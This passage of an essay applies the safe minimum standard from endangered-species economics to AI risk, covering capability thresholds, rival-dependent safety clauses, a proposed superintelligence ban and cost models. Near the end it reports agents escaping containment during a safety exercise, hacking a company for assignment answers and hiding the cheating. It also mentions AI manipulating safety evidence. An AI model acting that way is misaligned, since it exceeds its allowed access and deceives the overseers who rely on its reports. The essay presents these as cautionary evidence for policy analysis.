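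In both basins the estimated loss was far below 1 percent of regional output, and Berrens and colleagues concluded that it was nowhere near intolerable. This is evidence that protecting fish need not damage a large economy, even when the fish compete with people for scarce water.

But the percentage depends largely on the size of the region. A loss of $4 billion is also below 1 percent of a $500 billion regional economy, yet few people would call it cheap. A loss of $20 million would be tiny in that region but would be 5 percent of output in a county that produces $400 million. For this reason, Berrens, Michael McKee and Michael Farmer examined local impacts in a 1999 follow-up. A regional model can show that a country can bear the cost, while a local model shows who may need compensation. Neither measures the net cost to society, because output excludes the value that people place on the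 river itself. That net cost depends on the definitions of cost discussed earlier.

### How many extinctions the Act has prevented

The most widely cited estimate comes from *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019), by Noah Greenwald and colleagues. They found that four species had gone extinct after the government listed them, and another 22 possibly had. A further 71 were extinct or possibly extinct but were last seen before they were protected. By this count, the Act had kept more than 99 percent of listed species from extinction, and they estimated that about 291 of those species would have gone extinct without it.

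The count of losses comes from records of individual species, but the estimate of 291 prevented extinctions depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the Act. Greenwald and colleagues assumed that an unprotected species has about a 67 percent risk of extinction over a century, equivalent to a 20 percent risk every 20 years. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, roughly 285 extinctions would be expected among 1,700 species listed for an average of 25 years. Halving the risk lowers the figure to about 140.

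Nobody can observe the true risk, and it surely differs between species. Some species would have survived without the Act, thanks to state laws or the ban on DDT, a pesticide that was killing off bald eagles. Greenwald has a stake in the result because he works for the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups suing over the Gulf exemption. However, other researchers had earlier used much the same method and estimated 227 species.

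Critics prefer to judge the Act by how many species recover. *Trump admin gives economic interests more sway over wildlife protections* (Stevenson, 2026) quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who said that nearly 97 percent of the species ever listed were still on the list and that the government should measure success by recovery. Recovery is a fair measure of whether the Act achieves its stated aim, but a poor measure of a safe minimum standard. For example, the California condor has survived, but it counts as a failure by Burgum's measure.

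Slow recovery is also to be expected when species are protected late. David Wilcove and colleagues found in 1993 that the typical vertebrate had about 1,075 individuals left when the government listed it, and the typical plant fewer than 120. Many species were therefore probably in the critical zone before the Act protected them.

In *The effectiveness of the US endangered species act* (2007), Paul Ferraro, Craig McIntosh and Monica Ospina compared listed species with similar unlisted ones to test whether listing itself helps. Listed species that received substantial government money tended to do better than their unlisted counterparts, but those that received little tended to do worse. The comparison is imperfect because officials may list the species in the most trouble, and matching cannot remove every such difference.

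Landowners' behavior is one possible explanation. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines. They found that the closer a North Carolina forest plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and the younger the trees were when cut. Owners apparently wanted to keep out protected birds, whose presence would restrict logging. This supports paying landowners to keep habitat. Withdrawing the "harm" definition may remove the reason for cutting early, but it also lets owners log trees where woodpeckers already live, as long as they do not directly kill or injure the birds.

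## Applying the rule to irreversible outcomes from AI

Advanced artificial intelligence, like the extinction of a species, could cause losses that no later decision can undo. Some researchers fear that it could kill most of humanity, for example by helping someone make a weapon, or could permanently escape human control. Nobody knows how likely these outcomes are, and later generations would bear the consequences without having had a say. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop designed the safe minimum standard for choices with these features.

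The rule is appealing because it gives weight to an irreversible worst case without demanding precaution whatever the cost. Other arguments for caution about AI often set no limit on cost. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that experts are alarmed enough about AI to trigger the precautionary principle in international law, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known statement of the principle, calls for "cost-effective measures", which discourages waste but sets no ceiling on the cost. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This test helps identify which dangers deserve attention, but it also leaves open how much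 people should give up to prevent them.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot base its catastrophe policy on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because that reasoning implies it should reduce the risk of human extinction even at extreme cost to people alive now. Bishop's cost limit avoids this problem, but Shulman and Thornley do not need his rule because they think standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes.

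Nobody appears to have applied the safe minimum standard to AI by name, so the comparison is an analogy. Its parts match up roughly as follows:

| Part of the rule | Endangered species | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What society protects | A species | Human survival and control over the future |
| Threshold | The critical zone | Capabilities that call for stronger safeguards |
| Default | Preserve the species | Hold back until developers show that going ahead is safe |
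| Cost limit | Bishop's "unacceptably large" cost | Clauses that let a company proceed if its rivals do |
| Who decides | Public bodies | Mostly the companies themselves |

### Capability thresholds

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons. Another, which comes closest of the four to describing a critical zone, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

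The last threshold concerns AI that automates research, especially AI research. Anthropic considers it met if, among other possibilities, the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind AI normally grows 9-fold each year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate.

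OpenAI has a similar list. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind calls its equivalent thresholds critical capability levels.

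Crossing one of these thresholds is more like listing a species as endangered than losing it. The company is then supposed to add protection, and the disaster may never happen. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after Astra's result rather than abandoning the model.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on its forecasts for later models and its general pace of progress, rather than on the performance of its existing models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

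Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. The safe minimum standard also requires acting on a forecast. The evidence of a threshold for the cod south of Newfoundland became convincing only after the stock had fallen to low levels. But Anthropic attaches its strictest commitments to "highly capable" models, so a decision about its overall rate of progress leaves some doubt about when those commitments begin.

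### Developers must show safety first

Under the safe minimum standard, a species stays protected unless saving it would cost too much. The AI proposals would instead require developers to show that going ahead is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the company would write a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI accepts that this is harder to do rigorously for AI, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before.

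Anthropic similarly recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, developers also have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence, which the animals in a wildlife survey cannot do.

A safety case corresponds to a biological opinion, under the Endangered Species Act, that a dam will not jeopardize a species. An exemption comes later, and only if the dam would jeopardize the species. But a wildlife agency writes the biological opinion, while an AI company writes its own safety case. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether safety cases are adequate, probably through regulation.

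In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

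### Exceptions that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was close to a safe minimum standard with no cost limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that depends partly on what other companies do. Anthropic reasons that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research.

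Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. If it clearly leads its competitors in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" pausing but makes no commitment. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision.

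Other companies have written similar clauses. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

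These clauses differ from Bishop's cost limit. Bishop would excuse a society from saving a species if the sacrifice were too large, even if it would work. The AI companies want to be excused when their sacrifice might achieve nothing, because a competitor would create the same danger. This concern is reasonable, since a country gains little by sparing a whale that another country's ships will soon kill.

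The company judging whether its rivals are careful enough has a strong interest in going ahead. Each company can point to the others as a reason to lower its own safeguards, so all of them can do so without anyone deciding that the safeguards cost too much. In the 2026 Gulf exemption, an official similarly invoked an escape clause because of a feared court ruling, and nobody had to compare costs.

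### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a position closer to Ciriacy-Wantrup's "under all conditions". Their proposed *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (September 2026), from Sanders's Senate office, describes the ban as permanent and adds that the United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

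According to the sponsors, the pause would last until the regulator was ready, whatever the cost, and the ban would be permanent. This removes the excuse that a rival is going ahead, at least for companies under American law. It also drops the exception for intolerable costs that made Bishop's version attractive, so the country would have to bear the cost however large it turned out to be.

The cost depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On a broad reading, this could cover models people already use. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That part is narrower and much closer to the irreversible loss the bill is meant to prevent.

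### What reducing the risk is worth

Bishop left the cost limit to the public, but economists have tried to estimate what would be worth paying in the case of AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that Americans are in effect willing to pay to prevent one death. At that rate, he calculates, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Spending that removed only half the risk would be worth about half as much.

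Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. One danger Jones has in mind is that someone might use AI to design an extremely lethal virus that takes three weeks to cause symptoms.

Jones then built a model in which society chooses how much to spend on reducing the risk. Most of the scenarios he considered justified spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even if people cared nothing about future generations. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario* summarizes how the best level of spending changes with the assumptions. It was about four times the US defense budget in a scenario where spending could halve the risk, 8.3 percent of GDP a year with half as much initial risk, and 5.9 percent if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk. Caring about children and grandchildren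 raised it to 29.5 percent.

These figures are good evidence that a large sacrifice can pass an ordinary benefit-cost test, as Shulman and Thornley argue. But they depend on the probability of catastrophe and on how much the spending reduces it. With GDP at $90,000 per person, spending 1 percent of it, or $900 each, is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by about one in 11,000. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year. Nobody knows whether that much extra safety research would reduce the risk by that amount, so someone who thinks the probabilities are unknown cannot use Jones's model to set the limit.

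Slowing down also differs from spending money because it gives people time to learn how dangerous a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might prove disastrous. In its model, people learn about the danger over time, and after a disaster some sectors may be unable to switch back to the old technology. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous and, if it is, a 10 percent chance each year that it causes a disaster. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8 percent, so adopting it then is less risky than at the start.

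Adoption should therefore be gradual, and *Regulating Transformative Technologies* adds that it should typically start slowly and speed up. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly, because more is lost if something goes wrong. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly if they do not bear all the damage. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favor a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

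Gans (2024) objects that the answer depends on how people learn about AI's harms. If they learn mainly by using AI, delay also postpones the learning, and faster adoption may be better, especially when people can reverse it. Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting has the same weakness, because it assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone built the dam. Gans's argument works well for harms such as bias in hiring software, which a company can withdraw, but it is much weaker for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to apply what they learned.

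Both approaches treat restraint as a matter of degree, while the safe minimum standard sets a threshold. Acemoglu and Lensman support moving toward the danger more slowly but don't specify a level of capability at which society should stop.

### The benefits forgone may be enormous

Bishop expected preservation to be cheap, and even saving the condor cost only a few million dollars a year. Restraint in AI could mean giving up new medicines and much faster economic growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, turned to AI partly because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it down.

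Jones had earlier studied how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. A simplified version of the question shows how much depends on the value of extra wealth. Suppose AI would raise everyone's income tenfold but might kill everyone at the outset. People should accept a probability of death δ only if

(1 − δ) × u(AI) ≥ u(no AI)

where u is the well-being they get from a year of life. Say that a year of life is now worth six times what a person spends in it, so u(no AI) is 6. If well-being rises by the same amount with every doubling of income, u(AI) is about 8.3, and people should accept a risk of up to 28 percent. But if extra income adds less and less until well-being approaches a ceiling of 7, u(AI) is 6.9 and the limit is 13 percent. However rich AI made them, they should never accept a risk above about 14 percent.

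These limits are high enough to worry anyone who thinks the living have no right to gamble with later generations. They are also too high because they rest on the assumption that there would be no growth without AI. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of Jones's earlier model, includes growth from other sources and finds that it weakens the case for accepting high risk. If incomes would triple without advanced AI, the two limits in the example fall to about 14.5 percent and 3.4 percent. In an online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman likewise prove that faster growth in the old technology lowers the level of damage at which the new one is no longer worth adopting.

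Another reply is that most proposals would only delay the benefits. Suppose pursuing the tenfold rise in income today carries a 10 percent risk of death, and people care equally about each of the next hundred years. If every doubling of income adds the same well-being, waiting ten years is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to 8 percent or less. By this reasoning, a permanent ban is much harder to justify than a pause, and a pause is justified only if people use the time to make AI safer.

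The costs that companies have accepted so far are smaller still. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch, says that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable model in September 2026 after a series of safety incidents, and that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by six weeks. Constantin reports that new monitoring added about 20 percent to OpenAI's computing costs. These examples show that companies can afford some restraint, but a pause long enough to solve the main safety problems could cost far more.

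Rules can also discourage more than regulators intend. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law. A cost limit for AI would have to count such losses, which are hard to see because the products were never developed.

### Nobody has measured a critical zone

Biologists can sometimes estimate the population at which deaths begin to outnumber births, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the capability at which people would lose control of AI. Even the much more modest thresholds that AI companies use have been difficult to define precisely.

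In 2024 Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between its current models and the next threshold, because the science of testing models was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. In July it revised the threshold again so that AI tools that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

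OpenAI has suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from models that reason step by step. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more dangerous.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that conservationists seldom know the threshold either. A closed spawning season protects fish wherever the threshold lies, and AI companies can likewise adopt protective practices without knowing where the danger begins. For example, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage.

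This reply justifies precautions but does not show how many are enough. A fisheries manager can count fish and study other stocks that collapsed, but nobody can study other civilizations that lost control of AI. Smaller failures provide some evidence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. The incident shows that containment can fail, but not how close such a failure comes to being irreversible.

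Uncertainty about the threshold also weakens the economic case for stopping at a particular point, because Margolis and Nævdal's argument for stopping at the threshold is strongest when the threshold is sharp and its location is well known. Anyone who still wants to stop at a chosen level of capability needs another argument, such as fairness to later generations.

### Many rivals decide

Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop addressed their rule to a society that could decide whether to build a dam. Several companies in competing countries are building advanced AI, and each company controls only part of the total risk.

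Suppose five companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 4.9 percent. If one stops and the others carry on unchanged, the total falls to 3.9 percent, so restraint by a single company is useful. But if its departure makes the others less careful and raises each one's risk to 1.25 percent, the total returns to 4.9 percent. Anthropic's case for its competitor clauses depends on how much its presence changes other companies' behavior. Amodei argues that the effect is large, because employees and customers reward responsible practices and rivals then copy them. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

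Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company intends to publish a framework in January on the pace of development.

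The natural reply is that the standard was meant for society as a whole. A single fishing crew cannot save a stock by staying in port, so governments limit the catch for everyone. Amodei accepts this reasoning and proposes coordination with China and legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. A common limit would make the competitor clauses unnecessary for the companies it covered.

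Such a limit is harder to enforce across borders. The United States and China have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than an agreement on what either may build. Countries would also bargain over the limit, and those that expect large gains from AI would have the same motive to loosen it as the fishing groups in Eisenack and colleagues' model.

### AI might prevent other disasters

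Advanced AI might help people stop a pandemic or another disaster that could occur without it. The choice then has the form of the lottery game, because a society that holds AI back may give up its benefits and suffer the disaster anyway.

Suppose either a pandemic or a dangerous AI would cause a loss of 100, restraint costs 10, and a safe AI would certainly prevent the pandemic. The largest possible loss is 100 if the society builds AI and 110 if it holds back, so minimax loss favors building it. Minimax regret supported preservation in the lottery game when minimax loss did not, but here it also favors building AI. The largest regret is 90 from building AI, when the AI is dangerous and no pandemic would have come, and 110 from holding back, when the pandemic comes and the AI would have been safe. Neither rule supports restraint, however unlikely the pandemic is.

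This is a good reason not to base caution about AI on minimax reasoning, but it does not show that building AI is wise. If the chance of a fatal pandemic this century is 1 percent and AI would remove it while adding a 3 percent risk of its own, building AI triples the danger, whereas if AI would add only half a percent, building it halves the danger. A society therefore can't decide whether to build AI without estimating both risks.

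The comparison also depends on which AI systems are restricted. A government might allow specialized AI for designing vaccines while restricting more general systems, much as the Endangered Species Committee has to consider whether a smaller dam would be enough. If the specialized tools provided most of the protection, restricting the general systems would sacrifice little safety.

Amodei's example of a danger that AI could help prevent is other AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously. This danger is a strong reason for a careful company to keep building AI while others do, but a weaker objection to a limit that applies to everyone, because the limit would reduce the danger that the company's AI was supposed to defend against.
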